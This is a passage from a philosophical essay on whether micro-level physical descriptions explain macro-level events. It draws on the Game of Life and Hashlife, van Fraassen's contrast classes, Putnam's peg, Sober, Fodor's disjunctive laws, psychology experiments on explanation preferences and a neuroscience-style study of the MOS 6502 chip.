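The program also stores the future of each square's centre. In Life, a change can affect only neighbouring cells in one step. In a square 256 cells wide, the central region 128 cells wide is 64 cells from every edge, so nothing outside the square can affect it within 64 steps. The program can therefore work out the centre's state 64 steps later from the square alone. Whenever the same square turns up again, at any place or time, the program looks up the stored result. Doubling the width of the square doubles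 the number of steps the program can skip.

Rokicki tested Hashlife on a "breeder", a pattern whose population grows with the square of the number of steps. He reports in Dr. Dobb's that the program took less than a second to reach step one trillion and count 1,302,083,334,180,208,337,404 living cells. No computer could have worked through a trillion steps one at a time in a second. The breeder's population at that step can therefore be derived by a short cut, even though the answer is exact and comes from the cell rule.

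Hashlife works this well only when a pattern repeats itself. It starts more slowly than an ordinary program, and complex patterns can use a lot of memory (LifeWiki, *HashLife*). Lippert (2020) explains in *Life, part 35* that, in the worst case, advancing one square takes thirteen calculations on smaller squares, each of which takes thirteen more. If nothing repeated, advancing a square 1,024 cells wide by 256 steps would take about 63 million of the smallest calculations. Whether Hashlife offers a shortcut therefore depends on the pattern as well as the rule, and we may not know how much a pattern repeats until we run it.

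A long jump still doesn't prove what will happen at all future steps. In 2000, Nick Gotts found a 52-cell pattern that he was confident, but not certain, would grow in the same way as a breeder. Rokicki ran it for many trillions of steps and saw this growth throughout. That is strong evidence, but the growth could in principle change later.

A proof can cover a pattern's unlimited future if people design the pattern to behave in a known way. *GOL in GOL in HOL* (2025) describes a computer-checked proof, about 9,500 lines long, that a circuit built in Life runs the Game of Life. Because of this proof, if someone loads an R-pentomino into the circuit, we can work out what the inner game will show by simulating an ordinary R-pentomino, without following all the gliders inside the circuit. But we still have no known way to avoid the inner game's 1,103 steps. The same behaviour can thus have a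 short cut relative to one micro level while we know of none relative to another.

### Exact and approximate prediction

Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks the search for short cuts sets the wrong standard. He argues that computational irreducibility rules out only predictions that cover every case, extend over unlimited time, or are perfectly precise. Scientists never predict natural systems that well. Coarse-graining can also turn an irreducible automaton into a predictable one by discarding some of the detail. He concludes that Bedau faces a dilemma. If weak emergence requires perfect prediction to be impossible without simulation, every natural system is weakly emergent. If rough predictions count, computational irreducibility no longer guarantees that a phenomenon is unpredictable.

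But rough predictions of Life are not always easy to get from its rule. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found that simple models of its overall behaviour worked well only after he fitted them to simulation data. A model that started from the cell rule failed. He suggests that some of these macro properties are strongly emergent, but he derived them in simulations from the cell rule alone, so they are not strongly emergent in the sense that the micro facts and rules are insufficient. The failure of one model also doesn't show that all others would fail.

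Tabatabaei Ghomi's dilemma is more serious for weather than for cellular automata. Perfect precision is an ordinary standard in Life, where we know the rule and can list every living cell. We can derive what happens in All Life and Spreading Life exactly without simulation, but nobody knows how to do this for the R-pentomino, so requiring perfect precision doesn't make everything emergent. With a storm, we have neither a complete list of the micro facts nor an exact simulation. We can find out that every forecasting method we have works through the hours in order, but this falls well short of showing that no shortcut exists.

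## What exactly does a "why" question ask for?

An exact simulation of the R-pentomino gives the state of every cell at every step. Whether it also explains why the pattern settles depends on what the person asking wants to know. "Why does it settle?" could mean "Why does it settle at step 1,103 rather than a little later?" or "Why does it settle at all rather than grow forever?"

In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrates this ambiguity with a story about the American bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* calls the story apocryphal, and Sutton denied saying the line.

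The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than petrol stations. His answer works for anyone who assumes he will rob something, but the priest was puzzled that he robbed anything at all. Philosophers call the alternatives a questioner has in mind the contrast class.

### Topic, contrast class and relevance

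Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, builds a theory on this observation. He argues that a why-question is a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩. The topic P is the fact to explain. The contrast class X is a set of propositions containing the topic and its alternatives. The relevance relation R determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. The listener usually has to work out X and R from the conversation.

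His example of differing contrast classes is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the alternative is handing the apple back to Eve, but a bad one if the alternatives are other fruits in the garden. The relevant kind of answer can also differ when the alternatives stay the same. "Why does the blood circulate through the body?", where the alternative is blood that doesn't circulate, may be a request for a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or for a function (it brings oxygen to the tissues).

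A direct answer to a "why" question has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where P is the fact to be explained, X is a set of alternatives that includes P, and A is the reason. Anyone who gives this answer asserts that P and A are true and that the other members of X are false. A must also stand in R, the relation of relevance that the question calls for, to P and X. The same fact can have a direct answer relative to one set of alternatives and none relative to another. For example, paresis is a disease of the brain that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers do not, we can answer that he had untreated syphilis. But if every member of his country club has untreated syphilis, and someone asks why he has paresis when the other members do not, the question has no direct answer.

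A contrast can also make a question easier to answer. In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) discusses an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Lipton's taste for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, though it doesn't explain why he went out that evening. Gijsbers adds that the explanation would hold even for a man who hated all plays, so long as he hated the older ones more. Unlike the plain question "Why *Jumpers*?", the question "Why *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*?" lets us assume that he saw one of the two. Sutton's answer similarly assumed that he would rob something.

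Gijsbers also points out that "rather than" can join two separate questions. Smith and Jones could both have got paresis, so answering "Why Smith rather than Jones?" requires one explanation of why Smith got it and another of why Jones didn't. But if an essay competition has only one first prize, explaining why Jones won also explains why Smith didn't.

This difference depends on the rules of the competition, whatever the questioner has in mind. Garfinkel makes a similar point with a class of fifty students whose teacher has decided in advance to award one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A. *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger 2015) explains that the quality of Mary's exam does not fully account for her grade, because several students could have written exams like that. She got the A because hers was the best. If the teacher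 graded each student independently, there would be 3⁵⁰ possible sets of grades, or about 7 × 10²³. The teacher's rule allows about 3 × 10¹⁵ of them, fewer than one in 200 million. A person who asks about Mary's grade without knowing the rule has the wrong alternatives in mind, and a good answer would correct that mistake.

### Foxes and rabbits

Garfinkel applies the same idea to micro and macro explanations. In his example, a fox eats a rabbit in a valley. The micro explanation describes how the two animals moved until the rabbit was within the fox's reach. The macro explanation is that the valley had many foxes at the time.

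Garfinkel argues that these explanations answer different questions. The paths explain why a fox ate this rabbit at this place and time, rather than by the stream an hour later. They don't explain why a fox ate it at all, because if this fox had turned left, another would probably have caught the rabbit.

Suppose that 100 foxes hunt in the valley and that each independently has a 5 per cent chance of catching a given rabbit over the summer. The rabbit escapes them all with a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so its chance of being caught is 99.4 per cent. Removing the fox that actually caught it leaves that chance at 99.4 per cent, while removing ninety foxes lowers it to 40 per cent. Someone who wanted to save the rabbit would therefore learn very little from the path of one fox.

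The macro explanation has this advantage only because there are many foxes. In a valley with a single fox, the rabbit would have lived if that fox had turned left, so the fox's path would explain both why the rabbit died there and why it died at all. The number of foxes also doesn't explain why the fox ate this rabbit rather than its sister, since both rabbits lived among the same foxes, so we have to go back to the paths to explain that.

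Haslanger (2012), in *Social Explanation and Social Structure*, gives a similar example. On a Galton board, balls drop through rows of pegs and bounce left or right at each row. Where one ball lands is a matter of chance, she writes, but the structure of the board explains why so few balls land at the ends. With ten rows there are 1,024 equally likely routes, of which 252 lead to the middle slot and only one leads to each end. A record of every bounce would contain this pattern, but a person could read it all without noticing that more routes lead to the middle than to the ends.

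### A copper atom and a domino

A well-known example is meant to show that a complete physical history can leave a "why" question unanswered. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch asks why a particular copper atom is at the tip of the nose of Winston Churchill's statue in Parliament Square, London. His answer is that Churchill was prime minister and helped to win a war, that people honour such leaders with statues, and that they often make statues from bronze, which contains copper. A physicist could in principle trace the atom from the mine through the smelter to the sculptor's studio, along with all the atoms that pushed it. Deutsch thinks this would predict where the atom ended up without explaining why it is there.

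"Nothing" is too strong. The atom's trajectory does settle several questions:

- How did this atom get from the mine to the statue?
- Why is this atom at the tip of the nose, rather than another copper atom from the same batch of molten bronze?
- Why did it reach the studio on one day rather than the next?

Churchill's career doesn't help answer any of these questions. But the atom's trajectory doesn't explain why there is copper at that spot rather than air, or why the nose is Churchill's rather than someone else's. If this atom had stayed in the ground, another copper atom would have been in its place, much as another fox would have caught the rabbit. Similarly, in Haslanger's example of a dog treat inside a ball, explaining why the ball rolled into a gully is a better way to explain how the treat got there than following the treat through the air. The atom is in Parliament Square because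 it is part of the statue, so most of the explanation has to be about the statue.

Deutsch's physical history would cover more than one atom's path, though. It would include the atoms of everyone who fought in the war and everyone who wanted a statue, so it would leave out no event that contributed to the statue. He objects that a person could follow all of it and still not know which features mattered.

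In the second example, from *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagines a vast network of dominoes, each with a spring that stands it back up after it falls. Falling dominoes can carry signals, so the network can work as a computer. This one tests whether a number has divisors other than 1 and itself. Someone enters 641 and tips the first domino. One stretch of dominoes will fall only if the network finds such a divisor. An onlooker points to a domino in that stretch and asks why it never falls. We could reply that the domino before it never falls, or that 641 is prime.

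The first reply, carried back through the network, settles these questions:

- Why did this domino stay up at a given moment, rather than falling?
- Why did the signal take one branch of the network rather than another?
- Is the domino standing because no signal reached it, or because it is stuck?

The primality of 641 explains two things that the history of this run doesn't. It explains why the domino stays up for 641 but falls for 640, which nobody entered in this run, and why any other correctly built network, of any design, would fail to find a divisor of 641.

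But primality explains the standing domino only if the network works. If someone had glued the domino to the table, it would have stayed up for 640 as well, and "because 641 is prime" would be the wrong answer even though 641 is prime. The physical history is also closer to the mathematical explanation than Hofstadter's contrast implies. If 641 had a divisor other than 1 and itself, it would have a prime divisor smaller than 26, because 26² is more than 641. A network that divided 641 by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, and found a remainder each time, would have carried out a proof that 641 is prime. An onlooker could find the proof in the falling dominoes if she recognised that they were doing arithmetic.

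### Marr's three questions

The neuroscientist David Marr also used a machine that does arithmetic as an example in *Vision* (1982), where he argued that we have to understand any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

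Suppose a mechanical cash register adds £17 and £25 and displays 42. Why does it display 42 rather than 32? At the computational level, it displays 42 because a shop needs the sum of the prices, which is 42. At the algorithmic level, the register added the units first, got 12, and carried the one. At the implementation level, a lever turned the tens wheel one notch further. An electronic register could follow the same procedure without wheels, and one that worked in binary could reach the same sum by a different procedure.

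These are three questions because each asks for a different kind of reason, although all three have the same contrast, 42 rather than 32. In van Fraassen's terms, P and X stay the same while R changes. A shopkeeper and a repairer can both want to know why the register shows 42 and not 32, and still need different answers. People do also ask questions with contrasts specific to one level, such as "adding rather than multiplying" or "wheels rather than transistors", but those contrasts don't explain why the shopkeeper and the repairer need different answers.

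Marr warned against studying vision only through neurons, which he compared to studying a bird's flight only through its feathers. *What is reduction* (2013) describes the related frustration of a researcher who asks how a perceiver processes information about motion, is told about the organisation of nerve cells, and feels that someone has changed the subject. The complaint is fair if the question was computational, but not if the researcher wanted to know why a patient with brain damage no longer sees motion, since that answer may well be about nerve cells.

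### Could anything explain anything?

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object that if the questioner's interests determine what counts as a reason, any answer could be correct for someone. Van Fraassen's formal definition places no limit on the relevance relation R, so for any two truths we can pick a relation that only the first bears to the second. Suppose the first truth is that the Thames flows through London and the second is that President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963. In a conversation that uses this relation, the course of the Thames is the only explanation of the date of Kennedy's death.

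Kitcher and Salmon's own example is less artificial. The topic is that Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class is the other dates in 1963, and R is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets, together with astrological theory, might favour 22 November over every other date. Kitcher and Salmon conclude that van Fraassen has to accept this as an explanation, and that any adequate theory must restrict R to genuine relations of relevance.

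Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen had already restricted what can count as relevant. Following the philosopher Alan Richardson, they cite his statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". The questioner's interests determine only which of the factors recognized by accepted science are relevant to the question. Since accepted science does not include astrology, van Fraassen would reject the question about Kennedy without assessing any answers to it. Kitcher and Salmon had quoted the same passage but read it as a rule for judging answers. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also thinks that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstand the role of context.

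This reply lets van Fraassen exclude astrological explanations, but Kitcher and Salmon have a second argument. Van Fraassen holds that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is right about what we can observe, and that explanatory power is not additional evidence of truth. They argue that if he limits R, he has to admit that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting the observations. Lloyd and Anderson disagree, because we can find out what is objectively relevant only by consulting our best theories. They accept that someone with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence should not reject the question. A realist would say that such a person only seems to have an explanation.

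The outcome of this second argument matters less for micro and macro explanations, because both sides agree that people's interests affect which relevant factors they ask about but don't make those factors relevant. Someone uninterested in foxes can ask about something else, but the rabbit's chances will still depend on how many foxes there are. Wayne, in *Scientific explanation and disciplinary goals*, suggests a further limit: whether an argument explains depends partly on how well it serves other scientific aims, such as prediction and intervention. He allows that two groups of scientists can use the same models and still legitimately have different standards of explanation.

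### How much contrasts can account for

Different contrasts explain the exchange between Sutton and the priest, and many apparent disagreements between people who have different alternatives in mind. They don't explain the cash register or blood circulation examples, where the alternatives stay the same but the kind of reason changes. Van Fraassen borrows another such example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a physician cites bleeding, a barrister cites the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder cites a faulty brake, and a town planner cites tall shrubs at the bend. All of them could be explaining why the victim died rather than survived.

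Van Fraassen adds that, in a sense, we cannot combine these answers. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and imagines lower shrubs, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and imagines better brakes. But it can be true that either change alone would have prevented the death, so a coroner could cite both the shrubs and the brakes in one report.

The bushfire is a harder case. If we ask why a fire started on Tuesday rather than not starting, we can cite the lightning or describe the motions of the molecules in the cloud and the grass. The contrast is the same, and both answers describe the events that led up to the fire. The molecular account also answers a more specific question, namely why the fire started in exactly this way, molecule by molecule, rather than in a slightly different way. Someone could say that this is the only question it answers, but it may answer the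 original one too.

Gijsbers argues that explaining a specific fact also explains any less specific fact that follows from it, as long as the alternatives ruled out include the ones we now care about. For example, explaining why he went to *Candide* rather than reading a book also explains why he went to a play rather than reading a book. By the same rule, if the fox's path explains why it ate the rabbit at this place and time, rather than anything else happening, the path also explains why a fox ate the rabbit at all. Garfinkel can escape this conclusion by limiting the alternatives to other places and times at which a fox might have eaten the rabbit. But if the alternatives include the rabbit's survival, the fox's complete path rules that out.

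Garfinkel's complaint must then be that an explanation should not only rule out survival but also identify what would have had to be different for the rabbit to live. This demand concerns how much detail a good explanation contains, which philosophers discuss as proportionality. No choice of contrast class will settle it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg that won't fit through a round hole raises the same issue, since the peg's shape and the positions of its atoms can both answer the question of why it didn't go through.

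Van Fraassen would object to calling the molecular account an explanation before anyone has asked a question. He imagines an omniscient being with no particular interests, who never thinks of Caesar's death as an assassination or as a multiple stabbing. Such a being would have no why-questions. It would know enough to answer ours, but he denies that this knowledge would itself be an explanation. That seems right about the act of explaining, which needs an audience. But the being would know that removing one fox would hardly have changed the rabbit's chances and that removing ninety would have, whether or not anybody asked.

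## Does a complete physical description explain the event?

Putnam's peg is a cube with 15/16-inch edges. The board has a square hole 1 inch across and a round hole 1 inch in diameter. The peg passes through the square hole with a sixteenth of an inch to spare, but it won't go through the round one. The diagonal of each face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, so the corners hit the wood. Tilting the peg doesn't help, because its centre would still have to pass through the hole, and any flat slice through the centre of a cube is at least as large as a face. Each face of this peg has an area of about 0.88 square inches, while the round hole's area is only 0.79.

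Sober (1999) gives these dimensions in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, in a reply to Putnam's 1975 argument about the peg. Putnam held that the sizes and shapes explain what happens. An account of every particle in the peg and the board would be very long and mostly irrelevant, because an oak peg and a steel peg of the same dimensions behave the same way. He didn't mind whether we call the particle account a "terrible" explanation or no explanation at all.

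Putnam had already used the peg in a 1973 paper, which Lugg discusses in *Putnam on reductionism*. Putnam argued that we may be able to deduce what a system does from a description of its particles without being able to explain it that way, because an explanation has to bring out the relevant features and the particle description obscures them. Lugg replies that this may show only that the particle description is unrevealing. Someone could also say that reducing one science to another requires deriving the first science's laws from the second's, whether or not the derivation is a good explanation.

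Lugg also makes clear that a complete physical description has to include the arrangement of the particles as well as the laws. Putnam had objected that nobody could derive the laws of capitalism from physics without adding assumptions that are accidental from the point of view of physics. But derivations within physics need such assumptions too. To derive even an approximation of Kepler's laws of planetary motion from Newton's laws, we have to add that the central mass is much larger than the others and that all the masses are far apart. Similarly, pegs don't appear in the laws of particle physics, so we need to know how the particles in this peg and this board are arranged.

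### Too much detail and the wrong detail

Sober's main objection is that explaining too much is different from not explaining. It would be a mistake to say that the peg went through only one hole because it is green, since the colour has no causal role. The molecules do have one, because those at the corners of the peg press against those at the rim of the hole it doesn't fit through. We may not want to hear about the molecules, but our preference doesn't stop the molecular account from being an explanation.

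Someone could defend Putnam by asking what would have happened if the peg had been different. If it had been red, or made of different molecules in the same shape, it would still have gone through only one hole, so its colour and its molecules seem equally irrelevant. Sober replies that, to favour the geometry, we would also have to ask what would happen if the peg had a different shape while every molecule stayed as it was. That is impossible, and on the standard theory of counterfactual conditionals, any claim about what would happen in an impossible case is trivially true. It would therefore be true both that the peg would still go through only one hole and that it wouldn't.

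The comparison with colour also hides the fact that the molecules block the peg and the colour does not. If we imagine different molecules, the new ones block the peg just as the old ones did, but changing the colour only replaces one property that has no effect on the peg with another.

Sober adds that Putnam's reasoning would rule out explanations that people ordinarily accept. Suppose lightning sets fire to dry grass and the fire spreads to a farmhouse. The lightning was enough to ignite the grass, but a match would have done it too, and the lightning affected the house only through the burning grass. By Putnam's standard, the burning grass explains why the house burned, while the lightning is a terrible explanation or not an explanation at all. Yet an insurance investigator would accept the lightning as an explanation of the house fire.

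His other example is smoking. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂, and that nothing else contains them. The probability that a smoker gets lung cancer is then a weighted average:

Pr(cancer | smoking) = Pr(cancer | A₁) × Pr(A₁ | smoking) + Pr(cancer | A₂) × Pr(A₂ | smoking)

Suppose, using invented numbers in the formula, that a quarter of smokers inhale A₁, which gives them a 20 per cent chance of cancer, and the rest inhale A₂, which gives them a 4 per cent chance. Smoking then gives an 8 per cent chance overall. If a patient inhaled A₁, citing only her smoking understates how likely her cancer was. The two carcinogens might also tend to cause different tumours that need different treatments. The micro detail is therefore useful even though smoking, like the shape of the peg, is multiply realised.

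This shows that multiple realisation alone doesn't make micro detail useless. In the smoking example, learning which carcinogen a person inhaled either more than doubles her chance of cancer or halves it. But once we know that the peg is rigid and 15/16 of an inch wide, learning where its molecules are doesn't change the chance that it will fit.

### Breadth, depth and taste

Putnam thought the geometrical explanation was objectively better because it is more general. He cited Garfinkel's view that a good explanation still holds when we change its assumptions slightly, and he argued that general explanations help scientists search for laws. Sober answers that there are also laws at the micro level. He writes that science aims for depth as well as breadth, and that no objective rule ranks one above the other.

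Suppose one peg and board are made of oak and another pair of steel. The geometry explains both cases in the same way, but the molecular accounts differ. Some people will be satisfied to learn what the cases have in common, while others will find it more interesting that different materials produce the same result. Sober considers this preference a matter of taste, although he thinks whether something is an explanation at all is objective.

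Sober may be right about curiosity, but people often want explanations for a purpose. A carpenter who wants the peg to fit the round hole can work out from the geometry that she has to trim its sides to less than 0.71 inches wide. The molecular account of the untrimmed peg doesn't include this limit. Once she has that purpose, her taste doesn't determine which explanation will help her, even if, as Sober could say, her purpose is only one of many.

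Sober also thinks it is a mistake to treat macro and micro explanations as rivals. "Smoking caused her cancer" and "A₁ caused her cancer" are compatible if A₁ is how the smoking did it, and the evidence may support both. Scientists often accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its competitors do, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation. Someone might then worry that a finished physics would explain everything and leave us no reason to believe in psychology. Putnam's argument seems to answer this worry, because it implies that physics would explain some things badly. Sober thinks no such answer is needed, because inference to the best explanation helps us decide what to believe but gives us no reason to reject a belief that we already have good evidence for.

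Sober nevertheless thinks that physics is complete in a way that other sciences are not. If the physical facts now settle the macro facts now, then:

Pr(later event | physical facts now and macro facts now) = Pr(later event | physical facts now)

The macro facts add no information to a complete physical description, because anyone who had all the physical facts could in principle work them out. But physical facts can add information to the macro facts. In the smoking example, someone who knows only that a person smokes can better predict whether she will get cancer by finding out which carcinogen she inhaled. Sober concludes that if we explain an event by citing its causes, physics can in principle explain any event that a higher-level science can.

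Completeness in this sense is about how well we can predict from the actual state of the world. We can make the best possible prediction without knowing which of the facts we used made a difference. The positions of all the molecules let us predict that the peg will stick, but we would have to do more work to find out that its width mattered and the type of wood didn't.

### Do people prefer lower-level detail?

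Psychologists have tried to measure people's preference for lower-level explanations. Earlier studies found that people rate explanations in psychology more highly if the explanations mention the brain, even when the brain is irrelevant. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) investigated whether this happens in other sciences too. Their 259 participants were 147 online workers and 112 students.

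The experimenters ordered six sciences from social science at the top through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics. They wrote a good and a bad explanation for each of 24 findings, then made a second version of every explanation by adding a detail from the next science down. For physics, the added detail was about smaller particles or more basic forces. Experts confirmed that these details explained nothing further. Each participant rated 12 explanations from −3 to 3, either all with the added detail or all without it.

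One finding was that male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females, also bob more when they see another male. The good explanation was that males defend their territory in the mating season and bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad explanation was that males are looking for mates and bobbing is common in the mating season. The extra detail was that aggressive behaviour is associated with high levels of testosterone and similar hormones.

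Explanations with the extra detail were rated 1.26 on average, compared with 1.04 for those without it. Quality mattered much more, with averages of 1.76 for good explanations and 0.53 for bad ones. For social science, the extra detail lowered the average from 1.13 to 0.90. When the experimenters analysed each science separately, the preference for extra detail was statistically significant only in psychology.

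The wording of the lizard example may also have affected the ratings. The bad explanation doesn't mention aggression, but the sentence about hormones does. A reader could infer the good explanation, that the lizards bob because they are aggressive, and give a higher rating as a result.

Later attempts to repeat the result have failed. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, a record of replications of the journal version of the study, lists a 2023 replication that found no significant effect of the extra detail. That replication also found no significant difference between good and bad explanations, so it may have been too insensitive to detect much. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, by the psychologists Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), provides stronger evidence. They ran three preregistered experiments with similar and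 sometimes identical materials and did not find the effect. They suggest that it may be weaker than people thought, or may be changing over time.

Even if the effect is real, it is a fact about people's judgements and not about which explanations are correct. It would be a reason to distrust the feeling that an explanation must be deeper because it mentions molecules. It wouldn't support Putnam's view that molecular accounts explain badly, because the experimenters deliberately chose details that explained nothing, which makes those details more like the peg's colour than its molecules.

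People don't always want to go down a level, either. In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) asked 82 people to choose suitable methods for investigating topics in six sciences, and methods from the topic's own field were a common choice. Hopkins and colleagues had reported early results from a study of this kind, in which people chose methods from the same field 46 per cent of the time and from the field one step down 37 per cent.

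### Laws with "or" in them

Fodor argued that even if physics can explain every event, it can't explain the laws of the higher-level sciences. One of his examples is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. If two kinds of coin have the same face value but one contains more precious metal, people spend the poorer coins and keep the better ones. The coins and the people handling them could be physically arranged in countless different ways.

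Let P be the situation in which the two kinds of money circulate, and let Q be the later disappearance of the better kind. Let A₁, A₂ and so on be all the physical ways in which P can occur, and let B₁, B₂ and so on be the physical ways in which Q can occur. A reductionist can then try to derive the economic law from physical ones:

1. If A₁, then B₁; if A₂, then B₂; and so on.
2. So if A₁ or A₂ or any of the others, then B₁ or B₂ or one of the others.
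3. P occurs exactly when A₁ or A₂ or one of the others does.
4. Q occurs exactly when B₁ or B₂ or one of the others does.
5. So if P, then Q.

Fodor accepts that the derivation is valid and that each statement in line 1 is a law. But he denies that lines 2, 3 and 4 are laws, because a law can't consist of a long list of unrelated cases joined by "or". He thinks we have to derive line 5 entirely from laws to explain why it is a law.

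Sober doesn't see what remains unexplained. If the premises have to be true, given the laws of nature, then so does the conclusion. He also questions the claim that laws can't contain "or". For example, the law that water at a given pressure boils at any temperature above 100°C is a short way of saying that it boils at 101°C, at 102°C and so on. Someone could object that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, whereas coins can change hands in many different ways. Sober accepts the contrast but doesn't see why it would stop a statement that lists all those ways from being a law.

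He also points out that "or" is a feature of sentences, and that we can often state the same fact with or without it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the words "grue" and "bleen" for a related puzzle. Let "grue" mean green before the year 2000 and blue afterwards, and let "bleen" mean blue before 2000 and green afterwards. Then "every emerald is green" is equivalent to "either it is before 2000 and every emerald is grue, or it is after 2000 and every emerald is bleen." If laws are facts about the world, both sentences state a law or neither does.

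Fodor conceded that his ban on "or" was "not strictly mandatory", but warned that without it we would lose the link between laws and natural kinds, the categories that laws are usually about, such as gold or electrons. Sober replied that preserving that link would make the ban convenient, but wouldn't be evidence that the ban is correct.

Some philosophers argue instead that the list of physical realisations is open-ended, so lines 3 and 4 can never be complete. If they mean only that nobody knows the whole list, this doesn't affect a claim about what physics could explain in principle. Supervenience also implies that every possible physical state of the world either contains P or doesn't. In List's notation, the function σ sorts the states into these two groups, however many states there are. It is harder to say, without using the economic concept, what the states in one group have in common.

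Sober thinks that failing to describe a pattern is different from failing to explain the events that make it up. He writes that if we ask what pineapples and prime numbers have in common, the answer that both are "pineapple or prime number" is a joke. Likewise, perhaps only a higher-level science can describe what all the realisations of P share, but that doesn't show that physics fails to explain each event.

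### Two streams of gliders

Bedau gives examples in which the pattern seems to be part of the explanation. An irregular jumble of cells in the Game of Life that doesn't contain a glider gun could happen to release six evenly spaced gliders along the same path. We can explain the stream by following the history of each cell involved, and there is nothing more to say about why the gliders are evenly spaced.

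A glider gun can release six gliders in the same way. The histories of the cells explain how each glider formed. But Bedau thinks we can also explain the stream by saying that a gun produced it, since guns always release gliders at regular intervals. He agrees with Sober that these histories explain both streams, but denies that they are the whole explanation of the second.

If something destroys the six gliders after they have moved well away, a gun that fires every 46 steps will release six more in the next 276 steps, but the jumble will probably not produce another stream like the first. The original records of the two cases might both show six gliders with identical spacing, and neither would show what would have happened if something had destroyed them.

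A reductionist can recover some of this information from the rule of the game, because simulating one cycle of the gun proves that it will keep firing as long as nothing hits it. But this proof covers more than the history of the first six gliders.

Bedau adds that many changes to the pattern would have left the stream the same, as long as the result was still a gun that fires the same kind of glider. This is true, but mostly because he counts only changes that leave such a gun in place. Changing one cell can wreck a gun, so its output isn't stable under the kind of small changes Garfinkel had in mind.

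A variant called 2-2 Life is a better example of that kind of stability. A dead cell becomes alive, and a living cell survives, if exactly two of its neighbours are alive. Almost every starting pattern that is dense enough to grow becomes a disorderly, spreading mass, which Bedau calls "slime". He started one game with 30 living cells in a 10-by-10 square, and another with one of those cells moved. After 50 steps, both had produced the same sort of slime, although different cells were alive.

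The traffic jam during the transit strike is also stable in this way, since traffic that dense would have jammed the roads whichever cars were on them. The combined histories of the actual cars do not include this fact.

Sober could classify this fact as breadth and say that some people will not be interested in it. But a city official who wants to prevent the next jam can learn from the density explanation that she should get thousands of cars off the road instead of wasting her time persuading one driver to take another route.

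### A microprocessor with every part on record

In the Game of Life, a person can find out what would have happened by changing a cell and running the game again. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, could run similar tests on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and other early computers. Another team had built the simulation by photographing the chip under a microscope and mapping the connections between its 3,510 transistors. The simulation was accurate enough to run video games.

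Jonas and Kording treated the chip as if it were an animal's brain, with transistors in place of neurons and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, in place of behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each game and analysed the data with standard methods from neuroscience. Engineers already understand how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out using circuits such as adders, and stores the result. Jonas and Kording could therefore check whether the methods led to the right account.

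In one experiment, researchers disabled each transistor in a chip in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one, while the rest made no difference. The 186 perform simple operations, such as steps in adding two numbers, and have no special connection with the game that needs them. It would therefore be a mistake to call the ones needed only for *Donkey Kong* "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

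The other methods gave similarly mixed results. A few transistors' activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording show had no direct role in setting it. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brains, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence correctly found that the registers, which hold small amounts of data, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. None of these results showed how the chip processes an instruction.

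The study supports part of what Putnam and Bedau say. Someone can have a complete map of a system, a record of everything its parts do, and the results of disabling 3,510 parts in three games, and still not know which features matter. But the study doesn't show that the transistors can't explain the games. The simulation runs the games from the transistors and their connections alone, and engineers can explain how transistors form logic gates and how gates form adders. The study's methods failed to uncover this. Jonas and Kording also blame the methods, and say they could have looked for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

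They also describe limits that made the task harder. They simulated only the start-up of each game and didn't control which instructions the chip ran. Disabling one transistor during a game shows whether the game needs it, but an adder is a group of transistors, and a game uses many other circuits at the same time. To recognise an adder, an experimenter would have to isolate the circuit, vary the numbers going in, and see that the output was always their sum.

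## What makes one level the right one for a given question?

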